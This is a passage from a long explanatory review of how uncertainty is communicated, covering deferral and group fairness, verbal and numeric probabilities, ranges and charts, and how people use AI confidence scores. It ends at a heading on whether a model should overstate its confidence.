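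Abstention removes a model's least confident predictions, so it raises a group's accuracy only if the group's errors are concentrated among those predictions. Jones and colleagues proved that when confidence follows certain symmetric distributions, abstention steadily raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below. When they trained models to do as well as possible on the worst-performing group, abstention improved accuracy for every group, but this training requires knowing which group each case belongs to.

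These results don't show that deferral makes a hospital's decisions less fair overall. Jones and colleagues defined groups by combinations on which models were already known to do badly, such as fluid without a chest tube. They also measured accuracy only on the cases the model kept, and the outcome of the deferred cases depends on the doctor.

Suppose the cancer tool assesses 1,000 older and 1,000 younger women. It is confident about 800 of the older women and right about 780 of them. It is right about 120 of the other 200. For younger women, it is confident about 600 and right about 450 of them, and right about 250 of the other 400. The hospital refers every uncertain case to a doctor, who decides without the tool:

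| What is measured | Older women | Younger women | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone, all cases | 90% | 70% | 20 |
| Tool, confident cases only | 97.5% | 75% | 22.5 |
| Tool and doctor, if she is right on 90% of referrals in both groups | 96% | 81% | 15 |
| Tool and doctor, if she is right on 90% of older and 65% of younger referrals | 96% | 71% | 25 |
| Tool and doctor, if she is always right | 98% | 85% | 13 |

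The accuracy gap between younger and older women widens on the cases the tool keeps, as in Jones and colleagues' experiments, but the gap across all patients can still shrink. Referral raises each group's accuracy by the share of its cases referred multiplied by the doctor's advantage over the tool on those cases. If the doctor is right on 90% of the older women's referrals, she must be right on more than 77.5% of the younger women's to narrow the gap. Even a perfect doctor can't close it, because the tool is confidently wrong about 150 younger women and 20 older women, and she never sees those cases.

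The calculation assumes that a doctor's accuracy doesn't depend on which cases she receives. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by asking 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. When half of the images were smooth, people identified 72% of the smooth ones correctly. When 90% were smooth, they identified only 62%. People also did worse on the non-smooth images when most of the images were non-smooth. They may have expected a more even mix and switched to the other answer after a long run of the same one, although this explanation comes from an exploratory analysis.

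Deferral can produce such lopsided sets when one class is rare in training. When Pesenti and colleagues made one class of galaxy artificially rare, it made up about 90% of the deferred cases under two of the three methods they tested. They also tested chest X-rays, where collapsed lung was naturally rare, appearing in only about 3% of the training images. The methods deferred about 10% of all X-rays but between 38% and 48% of those showing a collapsed lung. If the condition was as common in the test set as in training, it made up roughly 12% to 15% of the deferred cases, a more even mix than in the galaxy test. Both tests compared classes of images rather than groups of people, so they are only indirect evidence about fairness.

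Deferral rates do not always differ between groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined models that predict pupils' answers and abstain on about 20% of cases. The rate was between 19% and 22% for every gender category, but it rose with age, from 15–18% in school years 5 to 8 to 22–29% in years 9 to 11. The paper attributes the rise to differences in prediction difficulty and does not consider it unfair. Equal rates would require a separate threshold for each age group. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* is more critical of abstention based on confidence, because small groups have less data and so tend to get less certain predictions. It proposes using evidence from the broader groups that contain them, and abstaining only when the evidence rules out every consistent prediction. This would reduce abstentions for small groups, but could give them wrong answers if they differ from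 the broader group.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) mentions the risk that institutions could also feign uncertainty to turn away people they do not want to serve. Researchers have proposed ways to verify stated confidence.

Even honest deferral can put people at a disadvantage. In the cancer example, younger women are twice as likely to be referred, and may have to wait longer for an answer. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) considers how UK equality law would treat such a difference. A threshold that applies to everyone can still be indirect discrimination if it particularly disadvantages a protected group, such as one defined by race or sex, and is not a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

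Sargeant and colleagues, including Bhatt, compare withholding uncertain predictions from the decision-maker with showing them alongside a yellow warning flag. They consider the flag easier to defend in law because everyone goes through the same process and the decision-maker keeps the information. Their argument rests on hypothetical cases about loans and reoffending, and they accept that flags could make decisions worse. For example, a lender might see a flagged prediction that an applicant will repay, treat the flag as a reason for doubt, and refuse a loan that would have been granted on the prediction alone.

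## Choosing words, numbers or pictures

People can misread even a well-calibrated probability. The team behind the breast-cancer tool could express one as a word such as "likely", a single number, a range, or a picture of the full predictive distribution. More precise formats give more information but take more effort to understand. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that precise formats suit experts, and that less precise ones can be enough for people who find numbers difficult.

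### Words

Most people prefer to express uncertainty in words. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, says that words feel more natural and that a precise number can suggest more knowledge than the speaker has. Categories also take little effort to understand. Bhatt and colleagues praise GRADE, which rates the quality of medical evidence on four defined levels, from high to very low. Without such definitions, readers have to guess where one category ends and the next begins. Each person tends to use a word like "probably" consistently, but different people mean very different things by it.

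The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, uses a fixed scale to express probabilities in words. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. Bhatt and colleagues report that the public took "very likely" to mean about 60%. Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) gives average interpretations of 62% for "very likely" and 41% for "very unlikely".

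Some groups misread the scale less badly. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, asked 223 volunteers from a university community to read 13 sentences from an IPCC report and estimate the probability its authors had in mind. Among those whose sentences contained no numbers, the median for "very likely" was 86%, although a quarter put it below 70%. They did worse with low probabilities, giving both "unlikely" and "very unlikely" a median of 33%. The test may have caused part of this confusion, because Budescu and colleagues had reworded some sentences into double negatives, such as one saying heat waves were "very unlikely" not to become more frequent.

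The error is much more consistent in direction than in size. Budescu reports that in a later study with 25 samples, 17 languages and almost 11,000 responses, people in every sample read the IPCC's phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

This pull towards the middle makes probable events seem less certain and rare events more common. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a review of how medicine leaflets describe risk, cites a study of 120 people taking statins. Their average estimate of the chance of a "common" side effect was 34.2% when they saw the word and 8.1% when they saw the numerical equivalent. For a "rare" side effect, the averages were 18.0% and 2.1%. Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers?*, reviewed ten randomised trials and also found that verbal terms led people to overestimate the risk of side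 effects. A woman whose probability of cancer is 0.2% might therefore find "very unlikely" more alarming than the number.

The best-supported remedy is to put the number next to the word every time, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". In the 2009 experiment, this cut the share of estimates outside the IPCC's ranges from 53% to 41%. In *Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, Budescu, Por and Broomell (2012) found that pairing words with numbers helped regardless of people's ideology or views on the environment.

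A table of definitions elsewhere in the document helps much less than numbers in brackets. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people statements from US intelligence reports and measured how far each person's range for a phrase overlapped with the official one. The average overlap was 32% with words alone and 66% with numbers in brackets. Neither a link to a table nor a box that popped up under the cursor substantially improved the overlap. One reason is that people rarely look at the table; in an earlier study that Wintle and colleagues cite, participants opened it only one time in eight.

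Even with numbers in brackets, 41% of estimates in the 2009 experiment still fell outside the range, partly because the IPCC's categories overlap. "Likely" officially covers 66% to 100%, which includes what the IPCC would call "very likely". Budescu recommends separate categories with limits that match ordinary usage. When he and his colleagues derived such limits from American answers and applied them to British and Australian ones, about 40% of the answers fell within the right category, compared with 26% under the IPCC's limits. Words like "probably" usually have no official definition when a chatbot uses them.

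### Single numbers

A number has a fixed meaning, but many people struggle to use it. In 2008, Galesic and Garcia-Retamero (2013), in *Statistical Numeracy for Health*, tested nationally representative samples of about 1,000 people each in the United States and Germany. Four of their nine questions show how quickly performance falls:

| Question | Correct, US | Correct, Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Which is the biggest risk: 1%, 5% or 10%? | 83% | 79% |
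| Which is the biggest risk: 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000? | 75% | 72% |
| What is 20 out of 100 as a percentage? | 70% | 73% |
| What is 1 in 1,000 as a percentage? | 24% | 46% |

Education made a large difference in the United States, where people who had not finished high school answered 40% of the questions correctly and college graduates answered 83%. In Germany, the figures were 62% and 81%.

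The last question matters for the cancer tool because, in the earlier example, the hospital refers women to a doctor at probabilities as low as 0.3%. A patient who can't convert 1 in 1,000 to 0.1% will learn little from "0.3%". "3 in 1,000" is easier to picture. In *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*, Schneider, Kerr and colleagues (2023) suggest using frequencies for probabilities below 1%, where percentages need decimals.

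Frequencies can also mislead, because people pay too much attention to the top number. Some see 10 in 100 as a bigger risk than 1 in 10, an error known as ratio bias. Others judge 9/11 to be smaller than 10/13, although 9/11 is about 82% and 10/13 about 77%. With the "1 in *x*" format, people can mistake a 1 in 700 chance for a bigger one than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number.

Using different denominators can make a treatment seem more effective than it is. *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* describes an experiment in which participants read that 5 of 100 patients who took a drug had died, compared with 80 of 800 who did not take it. The drug halved the risk of death, from 10% to 5%, but anyone who compared only the numbers of deaths, 5 and 80, would think it prevented 94% of them. Among participants with low numeracy, 71% overestimated the benefit,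 compared with 25% of those with high numeracy. If both groups had been out of 100, the comparison would have been 5 and 10. Bhatt and colleagues therefore advise using the same denominator throughout, preferably a power of ten.

Researchers disagree about whether frequencies are generally better than percentages. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, an article about explaining the risk of broken bones, states that people consistently find frequencies easier to understand. Bhatt and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive. Part of the disagreement may come from confusing how well people understand a number with how large the risk seems to them. Unlike "5%", "5 out of 100 women like you" specifies which group the number describes. But people also tend to see a risk as greater when it appears as a frequency, so a hospital that switched formats could change patients' choices even though the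 risk stayed the same. Schneider and colleagues suggest giving both, as in "5%, or 5 out of every 100 people".

Even people who understand a probability may not give it the right weight. They tend to treat low probabilities as higher than they are and high ones as lower. Bhatt and colleagues cite work by Zhang and Maloney, who found that the distortion follows a pattern in the log-odds. In a simple version,

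log(perceived odds) = *γ* × log(true odds),

where *γ* is less than 1. If *γ* were one half, the perceived odds would be the square root of the true odds. A 90% probability has odds of 9 to 1, which would feel like 3 to 1, or 75%. A 10% probability would feel like 25%. A 0.2% probability of cancer would feel like about 4%, and a doctor who acted on that impression would refer a woman whom the expected-loss rule would clear. The real value of *γ* varies, but research on risky choices has found distortions in the same direction.

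Which outcome a report mentions also matters. More people accept a treatment when told it has a 95% survival rate than when told it has a 5% death rate, although the two figures mean the same thing. Framing can also change how certain a number seems. Schneider and colleagues describe a study of personal COVID-19 risk in which people found "2% would die" more uncertain than "98% would survive". The usual remedy is to state both outcomes. *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials* lists this advice among the international standards for patient decision aids, which are leaflets and websites that help patients choose a treatment. *How Inclusive Are Patient Decision Aids for People with Limited Health Literacy?* examined 198 of these aids and found that only 10 described the same information both ways. In 49, at least one section gave probabilities only in words.

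People also need something to compare a number with. Before the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, officials told residents only that the risk was low, although it was about 100 to 1,000 times higher than normal for the area. Unrelated comparisons, such as the chance of being struck by lightning, are less helpful, because people don't judge risks by their probability alone. In interviews about COVID-19, people wanted to know how their risk of dying from it compared with other people's. The cancer tool could likewise show a patient's probability next to the average for women her age.

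### Ranges

When the prediction is a quantity, a single number doesn't show how far off it could be. A range does, but readers need to know what it covers. Charts often show ranges as error bars, which are lines extending above and below an estimate. Bhatt and colleagues point out that error bars are ambiguous without a label because they have been used for several statistics. Schneider and colleagues add that even experts misread them.

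The most important distinction is between a confidence interval for an average and a prediction interval for a single outcome. Suppose a trial gives a drug to 100 patients and nothing to another 100. Recovery scores average 55 with the drug and 50 without it, and both groups have a standard deviation of 10. The 95% intervals are roughly:

| Interval | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
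| Confidence interval for the average | 53 to 57 | 48 to 52 |
| Prediction interval for one patient | 35 to 75 | 30 to 70 |

The prediction intervals overlap almost completely. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen patient on the drug does better than one without it only about 64% of the time. But the confidence intervals don't overlap, so a reader could easily conclude from them that almost everyone does better on the drug. Studying more patients would narrow the confidence intervals but hardly change the 64%.

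Hofman and colleagues found that readers do make this mistake. According to Bhatt and colleagues' summary, confidence intervals could mislead people about the size of an effect more than prediction intervals could. A patient who asks what will happen to her needs the prediction interval, while the confidence interval is more useful to a health service deciding whether a drug works on average.

A range can also show how firmly a model supports a probability. In the 2009 IPCC experiment, some participants saw the official range next to each phrase, and others saw a narrower range within it. Participants were asked for the lowest and highest probabilities that "very likely" could mean. Their answers were 23 percentage points apart if they had seen the official range and 11 points apart if they had seen the narrower one, so they evidently noticed how precise the range was. The cancer tool could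 use ranges to distinguish the two women who both get an average of 50%, by reporting "50%" for the 60-year-old and "50%, but between 5% and 95% depending on the version of the model" for the 28-year-old.

This range would still make any value between 5% and 95% seem plausible, although every version gave one extreme or the other. Error bars have a similar limitation, and can make people pay too much attention to the values inside the bar.

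### Pictures

An icon array is a popular way to show a single probability, using a grid of 100 small figures or dots in which, say, 5 are red. It shows both the people who will have the outcome and those who won't, so readers can see the denominator and both the positive and negative frames at once. Pie charts also show the whole, but people compare quantities more accurately with bar charts.

Schneider and colleagues cite many studies in which icon arrays helped people understand the outcomes of treatments, especially people with low numeracy. It is less clear whether icon arrays work better than other charts. *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph* finds little evidence that they work better for people who are weak with both numbers and graphs. It also cites a survey in which people enrolled in Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, understood bar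 charts better than icon arrays. By contrast, *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?* found that women preferred an array of 100 human figures to other formats and read it correctly most often. The reader's skills may explain some of these differences. In a US national sample, García-Retamero, Galesic and Gigerenzer found that visual aids were most useful to people with low numeracy who were good at reading graphs. A patient who struggles with both numbers and graphs may need someone to explain the picture.

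Pictures of the whole distribution suit quantities. A density plot shows the distribution as a smooth curve that is highest over the most likely values. A violin plot adds the curve's mirror image, which makes it easy to set several plots side by side. Schneider and colleagues cite studies in which such pictures improved accuracy and took less mental effort than text or summary statistics. Bhatt and colleagues are more cautious because beginners often read the curve's height as the size of something rather than its probability. For example, someone looking at a forecast of a bus's arrival might think the curve shows the bus speeding up and slowing down.

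A quantile dotplot replaces the curve with dots that people can count. Kay and colleagues developed these plots for bus arrivals. To make one with 20 dots, a designer divides the distribution into 20 equally likely parts and puts a dot at the middle value of each part. Dots with nearly the same value form a stack. Each dot represents a 5% chance, so if three dots lie below 8 minutes, the bus has about a 15% chance of arriving before then. Bhatt and colleagues report that people estimated probabilities more accurately from quantile dotplots than from density plots.

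Hypothetical outcome plots also show separate outcomes, but one at a time in an animation. For two drugs, each frame might show one possible result for each, drawn at random from the predictive distributions. A viewer who sees the first drug do better in about two thirds of the frames can infer that it has about a two-thirds chance of doing better. This is hard to judge from error bars or violin plots, because the viewer has to combine two distributions in their head. Hullman and colleagues found that people compared two or three uncertain quantities more accurately with the animations than with error bars or violin plots.

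Animations take time, though, and viewers have to keep count. Someone who watches only ten frames could easily see an outcome with a two-thirds chance come up five times or eight. The evidence for using animations with patients is also weak so far, according to *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*, a commentary based on a systematic review.

Readers can take pictures of forecasts over time or on a map too literally. US hurricane forecasts use a cone that widens with time to show where the storm's centre may go, with a 66% chance that the centre is inside the cone at each point in time. Many people thought the cone showed the storm itself getting bigger. Plotting possible paths as separate lines corrects this error, but viewers tend to overestimate the danger to their home town if a line happens to cross it. In a test of COVID-19 charts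 that Schneider and colleagues describe, forecasts that showed six or more models as separate lines raised people's estimates of risk more than shaded bands or intervals did.

Maps can also use colour to show uncertainty. One design fades the colours towards the same grey as uncertainty increases, so that viewers can't distinguish areas whose values are too uncertain to compare. Designers need to choose these colours carefully, because about 4% of people have impaired colour vision.

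### One forecast in four formats

Suppose a passenger will reach a bus stop in 8 minutes and wants to know whether she will catch the next bus. An app could give her the same forecast in four ways:

| Format | What the app shows |
|---|---|
| Words | You are likely to catch the bus. |
| Single number | You have an 85% chance of catching the bus and a 15% chance of missing it. |
| Range | There is a 90% chance that the bus will arrive in 7 to 13 minutes. |
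| Full distribution | The dotplot below |

The dotplot is on its side, and each dot is a 5% chance:

| Minutes until the bus arrives | Chance |
|---|---|
| 6 | ● |
| 7 | ●● |
| 8 | ●●●● |
| 9 | ●●●● |
| 10 | ●●● |
| 11 | ●● |
| 12 | ●● |
| 13 | ● |
| 14 | |
| 15 | ● |

The words are the quickest to read but the least clear. A 15% chance of missing the bus is "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale but "very unlikely" on the one US intelligence agencies use, where the phrase covers 5% to 20%. The single number is precise, but it applies to only one arrival time. If the passenger stops for a coffee and gets there in 10 minutes, she needs a new number. On the dotplot, she can count 11 dots before minute 10 and see that she would have a 55% chance of missing the bus.

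The formats also lead to different decisions about when to arrive. Suppose the passenger loses one minute for each minute she waits and 20 minutes if she misses the bus. If an app gave her only the middle forecast, 9 minutes, she might arrive at minute 9. She would then miss the bus 35% of the time and lose about 8.2 minutes on average. She would do best to arrive at minute 6, with an average loss of 3.6 minutes. If the app gave her the range, she could do almost as well by arriving at its lower end, minute 7, with an average loss of 3.65 minutes.

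If the next bus comes soon enough that a passenger who misses one loses only 4 minutes, the best time to arrive is minute 8, with an average loss of 2.4 minutes, compared with 2.85 for minute 7. The range doesn't show this, because its limits depend on the forecast and not on how much time she stands to lose. She could work out the best time from the dots, but few people at a bus stop would do the calculation.

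Kale and colleagues found that the best displays for estimating the size of an effect may not be the best for making a decision. Bhatt and colleagues infer from this that simple rules of thumb may sometimes work as well as a complex picture. A misreading, like a calibration error, does harm only if it moves the probability across the reader's cut-off for action. Tests of how accurately people read a chart are therefore weak evidence about whether it helps them choose.

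### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Some organisations avoid these formats because they fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. Schneider and colleagues reviewed the evidence and found mixed results, but most of the studies, including one by van der Bles and colleagues in 2020, suggest that a numerical range around an estimate does not undermine trust. In some settings, disclosing uncertainty increased trust. Kreps and Kriner, however, found that ranges could reduce trust in science and in policies based on it.

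Vague statements of uncertainty seem riskier than ranges. Several studies, including one by van der Bles and colleagues, reported that phrases such as "some uncertainty" may harm trust. A likely reason is that without a range, people are left to imagine how large the uncertainty is.

The wording of a low probability can also affect how solid the science seems. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) ran eight preregistered experiments with 4,150 people. Participants thought scientists agreed less about an outcome when it was described as "unlikely" than when it was said to have "a small probability", although the two phrases describe similar chances. They also thought "unlikely" was based less on evidence. The effect remained after the researchers accounted for political orientation and belief in climate change.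 Organisations that have to use words for low probabilities may therefore do better with "a small chance" than with "unlikely", although these experiments covered only climate science.

Hiding uncertainty can also do harm. Schneider and colleagues describe an experiment comparing the UK, US and New Zealand wordings of COVID-19 test results. The early UK wording did not mention that a result could be wrong, and its readers were more likely to put the chance of infection at exactly 0% or 100%. They were also the most likely to say that someone with symptoms and a negative test should definitely not self-isolate. Readers of the New Zealand wording, which was more open about errors, were the least likely to say this.

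Most of this research concerns scientists and public bodies, whose reputations people may already know. A patient could react differently to an unfamiliar diagnostic tool. A doctor who sees a range of 5% to 95% for the 28-year-old is also right to trust the cancer tool less in that case, but the studies tend to treat any fall in trust as a bad result.

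## What people do with a model's confidence score

A confidence score is a system's estimate of the probability that its answer is correct. It should help people decide when to follow the system and when to trust their own judgement. In experiments with classifiers, people often follow advice more when the score is high, but in several of these experiments their decisions were no more accurate.

### A test with income predictions

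For *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) recruited 72 people online to judge whether individuals in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each individual, such as age, occupation and marital status. Each fact was shown with the number of people out of ten with that characteristic who earned over $50,000. Participants practised on 20 cases and then judged 40 more, gaining 5 cents for a right answer and losing 2 cents for a wrong one. They gave their own answer first, then chose whether to submit it or the model's. After every case they learned whether their own answer and the model's were right.

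Half the participants saw a confidence score, worded as how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. Zhang and colleagues checked that the scores were well calibrated. They also picked equal numbers of cases from each ten-point band of confidence between 50% and 100%, which made the set harder than a random sample. The model was right on 75% of these cases, and participants were right on 65% before they saw its advice.

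Participants who didn't see a confidence score switched to the model's answer about equally often at every level of confidence. Those who saw the score switched significantly more often when it was above 80%, even if they had to decide whether to hand the case to the model without seeing its answer. In Lee and See's terms, the score improved the resolution of their trust. But it made no significant difference to the accuracy of their final decisions. With 36 people in each group, the experiment could have missed an improvement of two or three percentage points, but probably not a large one.

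### What the person has to add

Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants' decisions didn't improve because they struggled with the same cases as the model. They were less accurate than the model at every level of its confidence, including the lowest. When the model was confident, they usually agreed with it already, so they had few answers to change.

Suppose a model is confident about half of its cases and right on 95% of them. It is right on 55% of the other half, which makes 75% overall. A person is right on 78% of the cases the model is confident about and 52% of the rest, or 65% overall. If she follows the model only when it is confident, she uses the score exactly as its designers intended, but does slightly worse than if she had always followed it. The second column of results shows what would happen if she were right on 70% of the low-confidence cases instead:

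| Strategy | Accuracy if she is right on 52% of low-confidence cases | Accuracy if she is right on 70% of them |
|---|---|---|
| Always decide alone | 65% | 74% |
| Always follow the model | 75% | 75% |
| Follow the model only when it is confident | 73.5% | 82.5% |

With 70%, she is still no better than the model overall, but the two together do much better than either alone. This gain depends on complementary skill, meaning that she has to do well on the cases where the model does badly.

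A person who is right on 52% of the hard cases could still help if she knew which of her own answers to trust. Otherwise, she will be wrong more often than right when she overrules the model. If her mistakes are unrelated to the model's, they will disagree on about half of these cases, and she will be right in about 47% of those disagreements.

Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage over the model by removing marital status from its inputs and telling them they had information the model lacked. This did not significantly change how often people switched, and it did not make the score more useful. But this was a weak test, because the model was right on 83% of ordinary cases without marital status and 84% with it. The other facts evidently carried most of the same information. A doctor who finds a lump that is missing from the records has a much bigger advantage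 over a model.

*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with 94 people and the same kind of income task. The model was right on nine of ten high-confidence cases and six of ten low-confidence ones. Showing its confidence made people less likely to give a wrong final answer when its advice was wrong, but more likely to give one when its advice was right. Overall accuracy did not change significantly. The score seems to have made people more wary of the model in general.

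The result is similar for harder problems. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 100 people visual puzzles with a missing part to choose, and another 80 people logic questions from the US law-school admission test. They selected the questions so that the AI was right on exactly 60% of them. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its probability for every option or an explanation written by a language model.

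| Task and support | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, answer and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Puzzles, automatic rule | 95.0% | 31.2% | 69.5% |
| Logic, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic, answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Logic, answer and AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who solved the puzzles without help got 24.6% right. All the groups with AI support did far better, but they did not differ significantly from each other, so showing probabilities had no measurable benefit over showing the answer alone. With only 20 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

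The automatic rule in the table accepted the AI's answer whenever its top probability was far enough ahead of the next one, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. It used the same probabilities participants saw and did nine points better than they did, almost entirely because it rejected fewer of the AI's correct answers. Cohen and colleagues devised the rule after the experiment, so its advantage might shrink on new puzzles. Even so, the probabilities contained useful information that participants did not use.

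Explanations worked much better than probabilities for the logic questions. This is probably because a reader can check each step of a logical argument against the question, so the explanation gives evidence about the answer itself, unlike the explanations in the used-car experiment. The reasoning in the visual puzzles is harder to put into words, and participants who saw a language model's explanation for them corrected only 16.2% of its wrong answers.

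### Where confidence scores have helped

Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, did find that showing uncertainty helped. They asked 445 people to judge incomes, credit risks or whether students would pass. One group had no AI, another saw the AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction and its uncertainty. Seeing the prediction made people much more accurate. Adding the uncertainty made them slightly more accurate still, though this second gain was barely significant (*p* = 0.049). People's confidence also matched their accuracy best when they saw the uncertainty. In a second experiment with 600 people, it made no difference whether the display gave a single probability or a distribution, or whether it used a needle or dots.

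The gain is easier to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' result because it is relative to people who saw the prediction alone. Hardly anyone did better than the AI on its own. In the first experiment, two of the 150 people who saw only the prediction beat the AI, as did seven of the 148 who also saw its uncertainty. People and the AI had the same information, so the scores probably helped because they led people to reject fewer of the AI's right answers. Hullman and colleagues argue that automation should do better still in this situation.

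Marusich and colleagues attribute mixed results elsewhere partly to poor calibration, and they checked their own uncertainty estimates against the true outcomes. They warn that nobody could do this in a deployed system. The check is also weak, because a badly calibrated model would pass it. They report that the Brier score was low for cases the AI got right and high for those it got wrong, but this always happens when there are two possible outcomes. The AI gives its chosen answer a probability above 50%, so its squared error is below 0.25 when it is right and above 0.25 when it is wrong.

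When an AI is much more accurate than people, almost any display can look helpful. Zhang and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan on detecting deception, in which the AI was right 87% of the time and people only 51%. Accuracy figures and explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, and their decisions improved because it was usually right. A display that only made the AI seem more accurate would have had the same effect.

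Studies of weather forecasts provide better evidence that probabilities can improve decisions. Marusich and colleagues cite several in which people made better decisions when given a calibrated chance of rain than when told only whether it would rain. In such decisions, one kind of mistake is usually worse than the other, so a 30% chance of frost can justify protecting a crop, but a forecast of "no frost" leaves that chance out.

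The classifier experiments above all rewarded right answers equally or simply counted them, so a rational participant with no knowledge of their own would have accepted the model's answer and ignored the score. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the breast-cancer tool, where one error is far worse than the other.

A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments, could help to separate these explanations. Marusich and colleagues cite one by Schemmer and colleagues (2022), which found that AI explanations may not generally make people's decisions more accurate than the AI's prediction alone does. There appears to be no similar meta-analysis of confidence scores.

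### Stated confidence and experience

People can believe a confidence score without acting on it. In Rechkemmer and Yin's *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (2022), the model's confidence accounted for about 11% of the variation in how likely people thought the model was to be right. It accounted for no more than 0.5% of the variation in whether they agreed with the model or switched to its answer, and neither effect was statistically significant. The model's confidence also had no detectable effect on how much people said they trusted it.

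*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) cites Rechkemmer and Yin's finding that the accuracy people observed for themselves affected acceptance more than a model's stated confidence did. This may help explain why the scores changed behaviour in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where participants got feedback after every case and could learn that high scores were reliable. A doctor may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was right, and so has far less chance to learn how reliable a score of 80% is.

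Stating an AI's overall accuracy can also make people rely on it more when they should not. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) cites a study in which stating any accuracy made people rely more on an AI, even 50% for a choice between two options, which is no better than chance.

### The person's own confidence

Whether people take advice also depends on how sure they already are. Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked 121 people to predict whether share prices would rise or fall after companies discussed their results. When the AI disagreed with them, people adopted its answer 42% of the time if they had been relatively unsure and 23% if relatively sure. Raising the AI's stated accuracy from 51% to 80% had a smaller effect, increasing acceptance from 27% to 36%.

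Holding on to a confident answer makes sense only if confidence is a good guide to accuracy, and often it isn't. In Ma and colleagues' income experiment, people with poorly calibrated confidence made more mistakes both when the advice was right and when it was wrong. Ma and colleagues then tried three ways to improve people's calibration. One group had to think of reasons why their answer might be wrong, another could bet on their answers, and a third got feedback on whether they had been overconfident or underconfident. Thinking of reasons and getting feedback both worked, although people found thinking of reasons more demanding. In a final experiment with AI advice, calibrating people's confidence improved their accuracy. They rejected less of the right advice but accepted as much of the wrong advice as before.

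The AI's confidence may in turn change the person's. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people judge incomes in three rounds of 40 judgments. In the middle round, they saw the answers of an AI that was right 80% of the time and had an average confidence of 80.4%. The gap between their average confidence and the AI's narrowed in that round. When they went back to working alone, the gap was still narrower than at the start. The effect was no smaller among people who only watched the AI decide than among those who took its advice. Giving people immediate feedback on their answers weakened the effect.

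Aligning with the AI's confidence is harmful when the person is less accurate than the AI. Participants were right only about 64% of the time without help. In the middle round, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so moving closer to its confidence took them further from their own accuracy. For example, someone who is right 64% of the time and goes from 72% to 78% confidence becomes more overconfident, even if the AI is well calibrated. In the first round, more accurate people were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but this relationship had disappeared by the second round.

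Some teams of people and AI settle disagreements by taking the more confident answer. Li and colleagues tested this rule with a third of their participants, and those with worse-calibrated confidence tended to have less accurate joint decisions (a correlation of −0.43). If people's confidence moves toward the AI's but their accuracy doesn't, comparing confidence no longer shows who is more likely to be right.

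It is less certain that the AI's confidence caused the change. Everyone saw an AI with the same average confidence, and no group worked alone throughout, so practice could have made people more confident anyway. Li and colleagues point out that some people who began above the AI's level came down towards it, but unusually high ratings tend to fall when measured again. An experiment that randomly assigned people a more or less confident AI would be more convincing.

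A single piece of advice can have a similar effect. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* rated their confidence in their decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was highly certain and 5.6 when it was not. The difference is small, and the cases where the AI was uncertain may have been harder for people too.

Displays of uncertainty can also lower people's confidence without any visible benefit. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) showed forecasts of care demand and staff absences to 16 hospital staff, 12 of them ward managers or their assistants. Participants' average confidence in their decisions was 5.00 out of 7 when the forecasts were single lines and 3.94 when a shaded band showed the 95% prediction interval. When the display also showed how well past forecasts had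 done, average confidence was 4.44, which did not differ significantly from either of the other averages. Participants' confidence was not significantly related to how well they answered questions about the forecasts.

Lower confidence is not necessarily bad, since staffing forecasts for a month ahead are uncertain. But many participants misread the bands. On a measure that penalises both missed days and wrongly named ones, they scored about 0.94 out of 1 when asked which days needed action, while they scored between 0.28 and 0.50 when asked on which days the forecasts were most or least uncertain. Some of the lost confidence may therefore reflect confusion. Sixteen people are too few to rule out a link between confidence and performance. Rollwagen and colleagues tested how well participants read the forecasts, but did not test whether they produced better schedules.

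### Whether a model should overstate its confidence

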